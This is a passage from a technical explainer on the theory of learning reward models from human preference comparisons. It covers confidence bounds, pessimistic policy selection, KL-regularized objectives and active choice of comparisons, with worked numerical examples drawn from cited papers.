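or a little less if no pair reaches the largest gap. For BL = 1, κ is about 9.5. For BL = 5, it is about 22,000.

The lemma of Zhu and colleagues has LB in the exponent where this formula has 2BL, which would give 5.1 and 150 in the two cases. That is a misprint, since their proof derives gaps between −2LB and 2LB, and Li and colleagues also use 2BL. Xiong and colleagues, who set L = 1, print the smaller exponent too. The smaller exponent would be correct if L bounded the length of the feature difference z rather than of each feature vector.

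Li and colleagues also computed κ while training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct features and got 172 ± 85. A κ of 172 corresponds to a largest reward gap of about 5.1, at which people agree 99.4% of the time. The κ in the theorem is a maximum over all allowed weights and all possible responses, so a value computed only from those that come up in training is probably too low.

### Using H instead of V

The proof with V gives a looser bound than necessary because it assumes that every comparison has both the smallest possible curvature, 1/κ, and the largest possible noise, 1/4. No comparison has both, because when a comparison is lopsided, the likelihood is nearly flat but the answer is also nearly certain, so the noise is small. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about a closely related problem, the logistic bandit, in which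 a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a yes or a no. The probability of a yes is the logistic function of a weighted sum of features.

If we evaluate H at θ*, each weight σ′(zᵢᵀθ*) equals the variance of the corresponding label, so the expected value of ‖g‖²_{H⁻¹} is Σ σ′(zᵢᵀθ*) zᵢᵀH⁻¹zᵢ. This sum is at most d, a bound that does not depend on κ.

We still have to account for the change in curvature between θ* and θ̂. Self-concordance limits how quickly σ′ can change. In the result of Faury and colleagues, accounting for this change introduces a factor of 1 + 2S, where S is the largest gap the model allows. This factor grows linearly with S, whereas κ grows exponentially. With S = 2BL and BL = 5, the factor is 21, compared with a κ of 22,000.

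Li and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for an estimator that processes each comparison only once. With probability at least 1 − δ, after every number of comparisons t,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_H ≤ β, with β of order √d (log(t/δ))².

The error in a reward gap is then at most β‖z‖_{H⁻¹}. For comparison, the radius for V is of order κ√d.

Someone who wants to keep using V can convert the bound from H to V. Every weight in H is at least 1/κ, so ‖Δ‖_V ≤ √κ‖Δ‖_H, and the radius for V becomes of order √(κd), up to logarithms. This is smaller than κ√d by a factor of √κ, about 13 when κ is 172. But the conversion loses part of H's gain, because it gives every comparison the weight of the most lopsided one. In the example, √κ times the V score is 0.75 for detail, where the comparisons are lopsided, and 3.8 for humor, where people split evenly. The H scores are 0.60 and 0.76, so converting loosens the bound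 slightly for detail and by a factor of five for humor.

Using H doesn't remove κ entirely. If every comparison along some direction is lopsided, the H score there is close to √κ times the V score. As Li and colleagues explain, this is hard to avoid when estimating the reward gap itself. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) and other later work on logistic bandits remove κ from the leading term, but they measure errors in probabilities, which barely differ between a gap of 4 and a gap of 5.

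The order of a bound also leaves out its constants, which are large here. With B = L = 1, d = 4,096, 30,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof by Li and colleagues give β of about 14,600, although √d is only 64. With the λ of 1.1 million that the proof requires, the bound on the error for a difference of length 1 is more than 13, even though the assumption B = 1 already limits this error to 2. The bound would fall below 2 only after more than 50 million comparisons along the same direction. The theorem is good evidence about how the error scales with d and κ, but it doesn't provide a usable error bar at this size.

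### When earlier answers decide the next comparison

Developers can use fewer labels by choosing each comparison based on the answers so far. But the concentration step in Zhu and colleagues' proof then fails, because V depends on the noise.

Suppose, for example, that a developer keeps asking people about the same pair, and people are evenly split. If the developer chooses the number of answers in advance, the final tally is more than two standard deviations from even about 5% of the time. But if the developer checks after every answer and stops as soon as the tally is that far off, the tally is certain to get there eventually. The 5% figure therefore doesn't hold when the number of answers depends on the answers.

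What survives is a weaker property. Once the developer has chosen a comparison, the next answer's noise still has mean zero, given everything that came before. A running total of such noise is a martingale. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, use this property to bound the error when labels are numbers and the estimate comes from regularized least squares. If the noise is no more spread out than a normal distribution with standard deviation R, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t,

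‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ R√(2 log(det(V)^½ / (δ λ^(d/2)))) + B√λ.

The bound is self-normalized because V scales the noise and is built from the same data. The bound holds at all times simultaneously, so it still applies if a developer stops collecting data at any point.

For a fixed vector ξ, the proof uses the quantity exp(ξᵀg − ½R²ξᵀ(Σzᵢzᵢᵀ)ξ), where g is the running total of noise times feature difference. This quantity starts at 1, and its expected next value is never higher than its current value. Because it is also nonnegative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A single ξ bounds g in only one direction, so the proof averages the quantity over all ξ drawn from a normal distribution. This average can be calculated exactly, and the result contains the determinant of V.

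This extra protection increases the noise term by a fairly small factor. With d = 4,096, λ = 1, R = ½ and 30,000 comparisons of length at most 1, the noise term is at most about 47, compared with about 33 for comparisons fixed in advance.

For yes-or-no labels, though, a single R again treats every answer as equally noisy. Converting the result to the H norm then costs a factor of √κ. Faury and colleagues therefore prove a version that uses the actual variance of each label. When the feature differences have length at most 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and at all times,

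‖g‖_{H⁻¹} ≤ √λ/2 + (2/√λ) log(det(H)^½ / (δ λ^(d/2))) + (2/√λ) d log 2.

This bound requires a large λ. With d = 4,096 and λ = 1, the last term alone is about 5,700. Faury and colleagues suggest λ = d log T for T comparisons, which makes the whole bound of order √(d log T). For 30,000 comparisons, that λ is about 42,000 and the bound is about 130. The data can add at most 7,500 to H in any direction, so λ again outweighs the data. A large λ is needed because the proof technique, when it uses the variances, works only for vectors ξ of length at most 1. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) concerns versions of these inequalities that don't depend directly on d.

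### How often a comparison can be surprising

The determinant of V also shows why comparisons can't keep getting high scores. If a comparison has a V score of s just before we add it, adding it multiplies det(V) by 1 + s². In the example, λ = 1 and the determinant grows from 1 to 100 × 4 = 400, so the product of 1 + s² over all 102 comparisons is 400, whatever their order.

If every z has length at most ℓ, then after T comparisons det(V)/λ^d is at most (1 + Tℓ²/(dλ))^d. Taking logarithms and using min(1, s²) ≤ 2 log(1 + s²) gives the elliptical potential lemma, which bounds the sum of the capped squared scores by 2d log(1 + Tℓ²/(dλ)).

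Li and colleagues state the lemma without the cap at 1 and for any λ, but in that form it can fail. With one feature, λ = 0.01 and a single comparison of length 1, the squared score is 100, which exceeds the limit of 9.2. The uncapped version holds when λ ≥ ℓ², because no score can then exceed 1, and the λ in their theorems is far larger than ℓ².

Xiong and colleagues use a related result that counts surprises directly. If every z has length at most 1, the score exceeds a threshold c at most

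(3d / log(1 + c²)) · log(1 + 1/(λ log(1 + c²)))

times, however many comparisons people make. For d = 4,096, λ = 1 and c = 1, this allows about 15,800 surprises. The true number is zero, since no score can exceed 1/√λ = 1 in the first place. A threshold of 0.5 is a fairer test. The formula then allows about 93,700 surprises, while asking about each feature in turn would produce three per feature, or 12,288.

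So the count is finite, but with thousands of features it can exceed the size of the dataset. UltraFeedback, which Li and colleagues used in their experiments, has about 64,000 prompts. The result would be more useful if the data had fewer effective dimensions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. If all feature differences lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, the formula would allow only about 1,140 surprises at the threshold of 0.5. Researchers use this kind of counting to show that methods for choosing comparisons reduce uncertainty.

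### When the reward is not linear

Suppose first that the reward is a smooth nonlinear function of θ, and some θ* still reproduces it exactly. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to this case by replacing each feature vector with the gradient of the reward at θ*. With sums in place of averages, their bound becomes

‖Δ‖_V ≤ C√(κ²(d + log(1/δ)) + λB² + nα₂(κ + α₁B)B²),

where α₁ bounds the gradient of the reward and α₂ bounds its second derivative, which is zero for a linear reward. The new term grows with n. The radius therefore grows like √n while the local norm difference shrinks like 1/√n, and the bound on the reward error levels off above zero. This may be a weakness of the proof. With unlimited data, θ* still minimizes the expected loss, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better argument would make the error vanish.

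The problem is worse if no θ reproduces the true reward. Suppose all 99 detail comparisons are between a short answer and a slightly longer one, and people prefer the longer one but would dislike an answer with three more units of detail. A linear model can't represent this. For z = (3, 0), the V score is 0.30, lower than the humor score of 0.50, yet the estimated gap has the wrong sign. The proof can still show that θ̂ is close to the best-fitting linear weights, but it doesn't bound the error of those weights on a new pair.

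### When labelers differ in reliability

The proof also assumes that, for a given reward gap, all labelers have the same probability of choosing the better response. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) drops this assumption by giving each labeler a reliability s. A labeler then prefers y to y′ with probability σ(s·θᵀz). The ordinary model has s = 1 for everyone. A labeler with s = 0 answers at random, and one with negative s tends to pick the worse response.

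If developers ignore these differences, the noise terms εᵢ no longer have mean zero, and more data doesn't help. Suppose half the labelers have s = 2 and half have s = 0. For a true gap of 1, labelers choose the better response 69% of the time, which looks like a gap of 0.80. For a true gap of 3, they choose it 75% of the time, which looks like a gap of 1.09. The fitted model shrinks large gaps much more than small ones, while the local norm difference goes to zero as labels accumulate.

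Rankings can change too. Suppose the true weights are 1 for detail and 2 for humor, and labelers with s = 1 judge detail while labelers with s = 0.25 judge humor. The fitted humor weight would be about 0.5, so the model would give more weight to detail than to humor.

If we knew each labeler's reliability sᵢ, we could correct for it by replacing zᵢ with sᵢzᵢ. This restores the ordinary model, with V = λI + Σ sᵢ²zᵢzᵢᵀ. A label with s = 0.25 then counts for one sixteenth of a normal label. If labelers with s = 0.25 had made the 3 humor comparisons in the running example, the humor entry of V would be 1.19 instead of 4, and the humor score would rise from 0.50 to 0.92. Because s is squared, a labeler who is reliably wrong provides as much information as one who is reliably right.

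In practice, developers have to estimate reliability along with the reward. Liu, Lu and Sun treat s as a linear function of what is known about the labeler, such as age or education. One part of that function must be fixed in advance, because otherwise doubling every s and halving θ would give the same choice probabilities. The joint likelihood is also not concave, so the curvature argument above doesn't apply. They alternate between updating the reward weights and the reliability weights, and prove that this converges if it starts close enough to the true values and the two sets of weights interact only weakly. They then use the large-sample distribution of the estimates to construct confidence intervals for rewards that account for the uncertainty about reliability. Those intervals hold for a fixed number of features as the data grow, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds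 at every sample size.

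## Choosing a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

In the offline setting, a developer has to choose a policy using only the comparisons that labelers have already made. The obvious choice is the greedy policy, which answers each prompt with the response that has the highest fitted score. The measure of success is the suboptimality gap, which is the true expected reward of the best policy π* minus that of the chosen policy.

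The average feature vector of policy π's responses over all prompts is φ(π), so the true expected reward of π is θ*ᵀφ(π). The greedy policy π̂ has a fitted reward at least as high as that of π*, so its gap is at most (θ* − θ̂)ᵀ(φ(π*) − φ(π̂)). By the central inequality, this is at most β‖φ(π*) − φ(π̂)‖_{V⁻¹}. The φ(π̂) term can make this bound large even when there is plenty of data about the best policy's responses, because the greedy policy favors overrated responses unlike any that people compared.

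### The pessimistic rule

Zhu and colleagues propose a different rule, pessimistic MLE, which has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the confidence set, which contains every θ of length at most B with ‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* are in it.
3. Give each policy its worst-case value, the lowest expected reward under any θ in the set: Ĵ(π) = min θᵀ(φ(π) − v), where v is a fixed reference vector.
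4. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case value.

Nobody has to search the confidence set. Let w = φ(π) − v. Then θᵀw = θ̂ᵀw + (θ − θ̂)ᵀw, and by Cauchy–Schwarz the last term is never below −β‖w‖_{V⁻¹}. It reaches that value when θ − θ̂ points along −V⁻¹w. So

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀ(φ(π) − v) − β‖φ(π) − v‖_{V⁻¹}.

This is the fitted reward minus β times a local norm difference. (The cap B on the length of θ can only raise the minimum, so the formula is sometimes a little more pessimistic than the definition.)

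In the example with detail and humor, let v be the features of a baseline response, and suppose the fitted weights are 1.0 for detail and 1.3 for humor. One candidate has one more unit of detail than the baseline, and another has one more unit of humor. The greedy policy picks the humorous response. With β = 2, the worst-case values are 1.0 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.8 for the detailed response and 1.3 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.3 for the humorous one, so the pessimistic policy picks the detailed response. With β = 211, the radius from the proof, both penalties would far exceed the fitted rewards, and the pessimistic policy would keep the baseline, whose penalty is zero. A policy that departs from the baseline therefore needs a smaller β than the proof allows, and the guarantee below then no longer strictly applies.

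### The guarantee

Suppose θ* is in the confidence set. Then no policy's worst-case value exceeds its true value, when we measure both relative to v. Writing J′(π) = θ*ᵀ(φ(π) − v) for the true value, and π̂ now for the pessimistic policy, we get

J′(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) ≥ J′(π*) − 2β‖φ(π*) − v‖_{V⁻¹}.

The first step is pessimism, and the second holds because π̂ has the highest worst-case value. The third uses the error bound once to replace θ̂ with θ* and once more for the penalty itself. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

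gap ≤ 2β‖φ(π*) − v‖_{V⁻¹}.

This is Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues in the notation with sums, where β is their radius for V. The bound no longer contains the features of the chosen policy. A response that nobody compared can still be overrated, but it has a large penalty, so the rule picks it only if its score is high enough even in the worst case.

The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*. If the comparisons contain little information about the best policy but a lot about a slightly worse one, the chosen policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the slightly worse one, even if the developer doesn't know which policy that is.

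### Coverage and the reference vector

Coverage is good when ‖φ(π*) − v‖_{V⁻¹} is small. If developers keep collecting comparisons in the same proportions, V grows in proportion to the number of comparisons n, and this length falls like 1/√n. Researchers usually divide V by n before computing the length and call the resulting constant the concentrability coefficient.

Pessimism requires only single-policy coverage, meaning coverage of π*. A general guarantee for the greedy policy requires all-policy coverage, which is demanding for language models because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with response length.

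Subtracting the reference vector v never changes the greedy choice, but it can change the pessimistic one, because the penalty depends on the distance from v and is zero only at v. Xiong and colleagues typically set v = φ(π_ref) for some available policy π_ref, such as the starting model. Then φ(π*) − v is an average difference between two policies' responses to the same prompts, which is the kind of difference labelers judge.

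### An example with four responses

Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues gives a problem where the greedy policy stays suboptimal however many comparisons people make. The problem has one prompt and four responses, which I label A to D.

The features are (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B, (0, 0) for C and (0, 1) for D, and the true weights are −1 and 0.1. A third feature, which is zero for every response, has weight 0.9 only because the setup requires the weights to sum to zero. D is the best response, C is nearly as good, and A and B are much worse.

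Labelers compare A with B n − 1 times, which gives an accurate estimate of the second weight. They compare B with C only once. C is better by 1, but the labeler picks B with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. If that happens, the fitted first weight is positive and as large as the cap B = 2 allows, about 1.36. With 10,000 comparisons of A and B, an accurate second weight and β = 4, the scores are as follows.

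| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted score | Penalty | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The greedy policy picks A and loses 1.0 relative to D. More comparisons of A and B don't help, because the result depends on a single answer about B and C. The proof bounds the expected gap below by 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13, where the factor 0.5 allows for bad luck in the other comparisons. As n grows, that factor tends to 1 and the expected gap tends to about 0.27.

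The pessimistic policy can pick D even though no labeler ever saw it. D differs from C in the same way that A differs from B, so the comparisons of A and B cover that difference. The penalty on D is 4/√(n − 1), and the guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks like 1/√n. The actual gap stays at 0.1 until n reaches about 1,600, because the penalty on D exceeds its advantage of 0.1 and the policy picks C. After that, the policy usually picks D, and the gap is zero.

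This success depends on v = 0, which makes C the default. The rule of thumb from Zhu and colleagues would instead set v to the features of B, which appears in every comparison. The penalties on C and D are then about 4, and those on A and B are 0.04 and 0. The pessimistic policy picks A whatever the labeler said about B and C, so its gap is always 1.0, which is worse than the greedy policy's average. The theorem still holds, because D is poorly covered relative to B and the bound is at least 8. But this dependence on v makes the example weaker evidence for pessimism. One answer isn't enough to determine whether A and B are better than C and D, so the pessimistic policy falls back on the default, which happens to be a good one when v = 0.

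### What "optimal up to constants" covers

Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues limits how well any rule can do with the same data. It concerns the case v = 0 and λ = 0, and the class of problems where ‖φ(π*)‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ Λ/√n, so a smaller Λ means better coverage. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², every rule has a gap of at least CΛ√(d/n) on some such problem.

The proof constructs d/3 prompts with three responses each. The third response has reward zero, and the first is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, independently for each prompt. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first response, or 6n/(dΛ²) per prompt. Because the choices are nearly even, the standard error of the first response's estimated reward is about 2 divided by the square root of this number per prompt, or 0.8Λ√(d/n). No rule can reliably detect a smaller difference,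 so every rule picks the wrong response for a sizable share of prompts.

The upper bound for pessimistic MLE depends on Λ, d and n in the same way as the lower bound. This comparison treats κ as a constant. κ is at most 9.5 in these hard problems, where B = 1, but it grows exponentially with B, and the upper bound grows with it while the lower bound does not. The result also concerns the worst problem for a given coverage. On the problems in this proof, the greedy policy would lose about as much as the pessimistic one, because both have too little data.

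Li and colleagues reduce the dependence on κ by using H in place of V. Their Theorem 1 bounds the gap by a quantity of order √d‖φ(π*)‖_{H⁻¹}, up to logarithmic factors. This is smaller than the bound above by a factor of at least √κ, the same improvement as for the reward error. The theorem has no reference vector, so features that all responses share can make the bound larger, but the proof above also works with H and a nonzero reference vector v.

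The bound improves, but it's unclear how much a trained policy would. In an experiment with 30,000 fixed comparisons, Li and colleagues found that their estimator gave a more accurate reward model than ordinary maximum likelihood training, mostly when it had fewer than 10,000 comparisons. They didn't test the pessimistic policy.

### Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers rarely maximize reward alone. They also subtract a KL penalty, which Xiong and colleagues build into the objective:

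J(π) = expected reward of π − τ · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and τ sets the strength of the penalty. For a reward r, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ). With τ = 0.5, an extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by e², about 7.4. The best policy is therefore random, and the rule has to handle a spread of responses to each prompt.

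Xiong and colleagues consider two ways to be pessimistic. One subtracts β‖φ(π) − v‖_{V⁻¹} from the objective, which penalizes the policy's average features. The other subtracts β‖φ(x,y) − v‖_{V⁻¹} from the score of each response and then optimizes as usual. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for any comparison policy π,

- with the average penalty, J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β‖φ(π) − v‖_{V⁻¹};
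- with the per-response penalty, J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β·E‖φ(x,y) − v‖_{V⁻¹} − τ·E[KL(π‖π̂)], where E averages over prompts and, in the first term, over π's responses.

The proof is nearly the same as before. The second bound has an extra KL term because π̂ exactly maximizes the penalized score minus the KL penalty, so any other policy achieves a lower value of this objective, by τ times its KL divergence from π̂.

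The norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms (Jensen's inequality), so the average penalty is never larger than the per-response penalty. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, one with one more unit of humor than v and the other with one unit less. Its average features equal v, so the average penalty is zero, while the per-response penalty is 0.50β. Zero is correct here because an error in the humor weight makes the estimated reward too high for one response and too low for the other by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the expected reward.

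The per-response penalty is much easier to use, though, because it gives each response a new score that a developer can pass to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. The average penalty depends on all prompts and responses together and can't be split into a score for each response.

Using one v for all prompts can make the penalty nearly the same for every response to a prompt. Suppose a third feature depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's length. Two responses to the same prompt never differ in it, so its entry in V stays at λ = 1. For a prompt 5 units from the average in this feature, the per-response penalty is β√(25 + 0.01) = 5.00β for an extra unit of detail and β√(25 + 0.25) = 5.02β for an extra unit of humor. The difference has shrunk from 0.40β to about 0.02β, so pessimism hardly affects which response scores highest. Using a separate reference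 vector for each prompt, such as the average features of the starting model's responses to it, fixes this. The proof still works because the change shifts all scores for a prompt equally.

The average penalty also guarantees improvement over the reference policy π₀ when v = φ(π₀). If we take π₀ as the comparison policy, the right side of the bound is zero, so the chosen policy is at least as good as π₀ whatever the coverage, as Xiong and colleagues point out. Since the KL penalty is zero for π₀, the chosen policy's true expected reward exceeds that of π₀ by at least τ times the divergence between them. The per-response penalty doesn't give this guarantee, because individual responses from π₀ differ from their average.

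### Fewer comparisons with a KL penalty

The bounds so far shrink like 1/√n, so halving the gap in J takes four times as many comparisons. With a KL penalty, these bounds are too pessimistic. For small errors, the gap is about the variance of the score error across responses, divided by 2τ. Suppose the best policy picks two responses equally often, the fitted reward difference between them is wrong by 0.2, and τ = 1. The gap in J is then about 0.005. Halving the error to 0.1 cuts the gap to a quarter, because the policy shifts less and each unit of shift lowers J by less.

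Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use this to prove that reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε samples under single-policy coverage, compared with 1/ε² in the bound of Xiong and colleagues. Their main result is for numerical rewards and data sampled from the starting model, and they extend it to comparisons. They measure coverage by D². For linear rewards, this is the squared local norm under the matrix divided by n, averaged over the best policy's responses. The number of samples also grows like 1/τ, so the result improves on the 1/ε² bound only when ε is smaller than roughly τ.

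Zhao and colleagues show that coverage still matters by proving a lower bound proportional to C, the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for a response to the starting model's. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) restates the two results in terms of n, with the gap at most of order D²/(τn) and at least of order C/(τn), up to logarithms and the complexity of the reward class. The two bounds don't quite match, since neither D² nor C bounds the other up to a constant.

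Pessimism matters most when the KL penalty is weak, because a strong penalty already limits drift. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), so data from the starting model always cover that policy to some extent. The factor is 2.7 for τ = 1 and about 22,000 for τ = 0.1. This fits the summary in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), where methods without pessimism reach the 1/ε rate either under all-policy coverage or, with an extra factor exponential in 1/τ, under coverage by the reference policy. Pessimism makes that factor polynomial. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for problems with several steps, where pessimism removes an explicit exponential dependence on both 1/τ and the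 number of steps.

Changing the penalty can also remove the need for pessimism. KL belongs to a family of divergences, each defined by a convex function f. When f is strongly convex, which it is not for KL, Zhao and colleagues reach the 1/ε rate without pessimism or a coverage condition. This result is limited because the gap is measured against the best policy under the same penalty, and a harsher penalty keeps that policy closer to the starting model.

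### Standard deviation or variance

All these rules subtract a multiple of the local norm difference, which behaves like a standard deviation. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty proportional to the variance. They treat the reward of each response as a random variable and imagine an adversary who can replace its distribution with a worse one, paying τ times the KL divergence between the two. The resulting effective reward is

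r̃ = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)].

If r is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, this equals μ − s²/(2τ). Lowering the mean by m adds a penalty of τm²/(2s²), so the adversary's best choice is m = s²/τ, and the penalty cancels half of that reduction. With the confidence set, the adversary can lower the reward by up to βs without penalty, but no further, which gives μ − βs.

The two penalties are equal when s = 2βτ, which is 0.4 for β = 2 and τ = 0.1. The H scores in the running example are 0.60 for detail and 0.76 for humor, so the standard-deviation penalties are 1.2 and 1.5, and the variance penalties are 1.8 and 2.9. If enough new data cut both scores to a tenth of these values, the standard-deviation penalties would be 0.12 and 0.15, but the variance penalties would be only 0.018 and 0.029. The variance penalty for detail would then be 0.3 standard deviations, and the true reward would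 fall below the penalized score about 38% of the time. The variance rule therefore doesn't give a lower confidence bound, and the first step of the proof above fails. The rule may still perform well, but it needs a different justification. Zhao and colleagues get the faster 1/ε rate with a standard-deviation penalty, so that rate doesn't require a variance penalty either.

The variance rule has the advantage that τ fixes its strength, leaving nothing to tune, but only if the adversary's penalty coefficient equals the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity and note that they play different roles and need not be equal. Their Bayesian derivation, which has no adversary, instead gives μ + s²/(2τ), which rewards uncertainty. The minus sign in the variance rule comes from the decision to guard against the worst case.

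The formula is also exact only for normal distributions. Unanimous choices leave a long upper tail in the posterior. This tail increases the variance but is of little use to an adversary who wants low rewards, so the variance formula penalizes the unanimously preferred response too heavily.

### When coverage is poor

If ‖φ(π*) − v‖_{V⁻¹} is large, the bound on the gap can exceed the largest gap that the assumptions allow, which makes it uninformative. The guarantee of doing at least as well as the starting model still holds, but a developer could meet it by not training at all. In the running example, the pessimistic policy gives up the funnier response even if people do like humor more than detail. This loss may be large when the best responses are unlike those the starting model produces.

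The guarantee also applies only to the average over prompts. A policy can beat the starting model on average and still do worse on medical questions, for example, if they make up a small share of the prompts.

A more serious problem arises when coverage looks good but the linear model is wrong. In the earlier example, people like slightly longer answers but dislike very long ones, yet the very long answers get a high score and only a small penalty. A policy chosen pessimistically then favors them, because the penalty accounts only for errors that more comparisons of the same kind would correct.

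When there are too few comparisons, which responses are compared matters more than the number of labels. In the four-response example, the choice between B and C would still depend on one label after another million comparisons of A with B, but a few dozen comparisons of B with C would probably settle it.

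## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer who can still collect labels can use the local norm difference to choose which comparisons to ask for. The basic rule is to compute √(zᵀV⁻¹z) for every available pair of responses, ask people about the pair with the largest value, add its zzᵀ to V, and repeat. In the four-response example, the developer would ask about A and C or about B and D, because both pairs differ in the poorly covered first feature.

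In the example with detail and humor, V starts with 100 and 4 on its diagonal. If the candidates are the three pairs from before (detail only, humor only, both), the rule picks the humor-only pair 96 times in a row. Both diagonal entries are then 100, and all three pairs score 0.10. Because V doesn't depend on the labels, the developer could write the whole list of questions in advance. With H, each answer changes the estimate of θ, which can change the next question.

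### Why the largest uncertainty has to fall

V only grows, so no pair's V score ever rises. If s is the largest score when the developer picks the T-th question, every earlier question had a score of at least s. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of the squared scores, as long as none exceeds 1, and T of them are at least s². So

s ≤ √((2d/T) · log(1 + Tℓ²/(dλ))),

where ℓ bounds the length of each z. The largest remaining uncertainty therefore falls like √(d/T), up to a logarithm. For d = 4,096 and λ = 1, with comparisons of length at most 1, this guarantees that every score is below 0.5 after about 109,000 questions. If responses could differ in any direction, 12,288 questions would actually be enough, so the bound is loose by a factor of about nine.

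This also removes the need for pessimism. The best response to a prompt and the greedy policy's choice form a pair that the developer could have asked about, so the pair's score is at most s. The greedy policy's gap is therefore at most βs at every prompt, with no condition on coverage. The radius for H is of order √d, and the H score is at most √κ times the V score, so the gap is of order d√(κ/T).

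The argument holds only if the developer can ask about any pair that the policy will later choose between. A pool of 64,000 prompts with two responses each doesn't meet this condition, because the trained policy will generate responses that aren't in the pool.

### An example where random prompts fail

Developers usually draw prompts at random from a pool. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem where random sampling works poorly.

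There are N prompts with two responses each. At N − 1 of them, the better response differs from the worse one by z = (1, 0). At the remaining prompt, z = (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are θ* = α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response has a reward α/2 higher than the worse one at every prompt.

Suppose the developer draws T prompts at random, with T much smaller than N. Most likely, all are common. If α = 2 log(N − 1), people pick the better response with probability 1 − 1/N, so most likely all T answers favor the better response. Both happen with probability (1 − 1/N)^(2T), which is at least 1 − 2T/N. The data then consist of T identical answers about z = (1, 0). The likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, so the MLE with length at most α is (α, 0). At the rare prompt, the estimated gap is −α/2, and the greedy policy picks the worse response.

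With N = 10,001 and T = 100, this happens with probability at least 0.98, and the loss at the rare prompt is 9.2. Penalizing large weights wouldn't help, because the first weight would shrink but stay positive, and the second would stay at zero.

The maximum-uncertainty rule avoids the problem by the second question. Suppose the first question is about a common prompt and λ = 1. Then V has diagonal entries 2 and 1, so common prompts score 0.71, the rare prompt scores 0.94, and the rule asks about the rare prompt next. If both answers favor the better response, the MLE of length at most α lies halfway between the two feature differences, which is θ*.

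Das and colleagues measure the gap in this example at the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,001 prompts, the loss is only about 0.0009. The gap also stays constant only while T is much smaller than N. With 50,000 labels, the developer would expect to draw the rare prompt five times. So the result counts against random sampling mainly when the pool is much larger than the labeling budget and rare prompts are important, as they may be for safety.

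### The algorithm and its rate

In each round, Das and colleagues' Active Preference Optimization (APO) algorithm fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood, recomputes H at θ̂, and asks for a comparison on the prompt and pair of responses with the largest H score. At the end, it averages the estimates from all rounds and picks the response with the highest reward under the average weights. Averaging helps because recomputing H at a new estimate can raise a pair's H score, so the largest score in the last round may not be the smallest across rounds, but the average of the largest scores is still small.

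Their Theorem 4.3 bounds the gap at the worst prompt by a quantity of order d√(κ/T), up to logarithms and a factor that grows with the cap on the length of θ. An earlier method, which picks the second response at random, has a bound proportional to κ instead of √κ. They argue that a random second response wastes labels, since people will almost always prefer the first.

The direct calculation shows that APO beats random sampling on the paper's example, but this theorem doesn't prove it. The allowed gaps there reach 18.4, so κ is about 100 million. Even without the constants, d√(κ/T) falls below 9.2 only after about 4.7 million labels, and by then random sampling would have drawn the rare prompt hundreds of times.

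Li and colleagues use the same selection rule with their one-pass estimator, and their Theorem 2 gives the same rate. But with the very large λ that the theorem requires, the rule would pick the pairs whose features differ most, regardless of which pairs people had already compared.

### What choosing comparisons gained

In their experiments, Das and colleagues replace H with V, which takes less computation to update, and pick a whole batch of the highest-scoring pairs before updating V. A batch can then contain many near-duplicates. Updating V after every pick would avoid this without extra labeling.

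They fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and had a sentiment classifier label the more positive continuation as preferred in each of 5,000 pairs. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO picked was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% of the pairs beat one trained with the random 40% in about 60% of comparisons.

A second experiment used Gemma-2b and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. APO again won about 60% of comparisons, this time with 2,000 labels for each method. But the training set had more closely matched pairs than the original data, with 56% having a reward difference below 1, compared with 43%. The researchers chose this mixture because random selection is more likely to do badly on it, so the result probably overstates the usual benefit.

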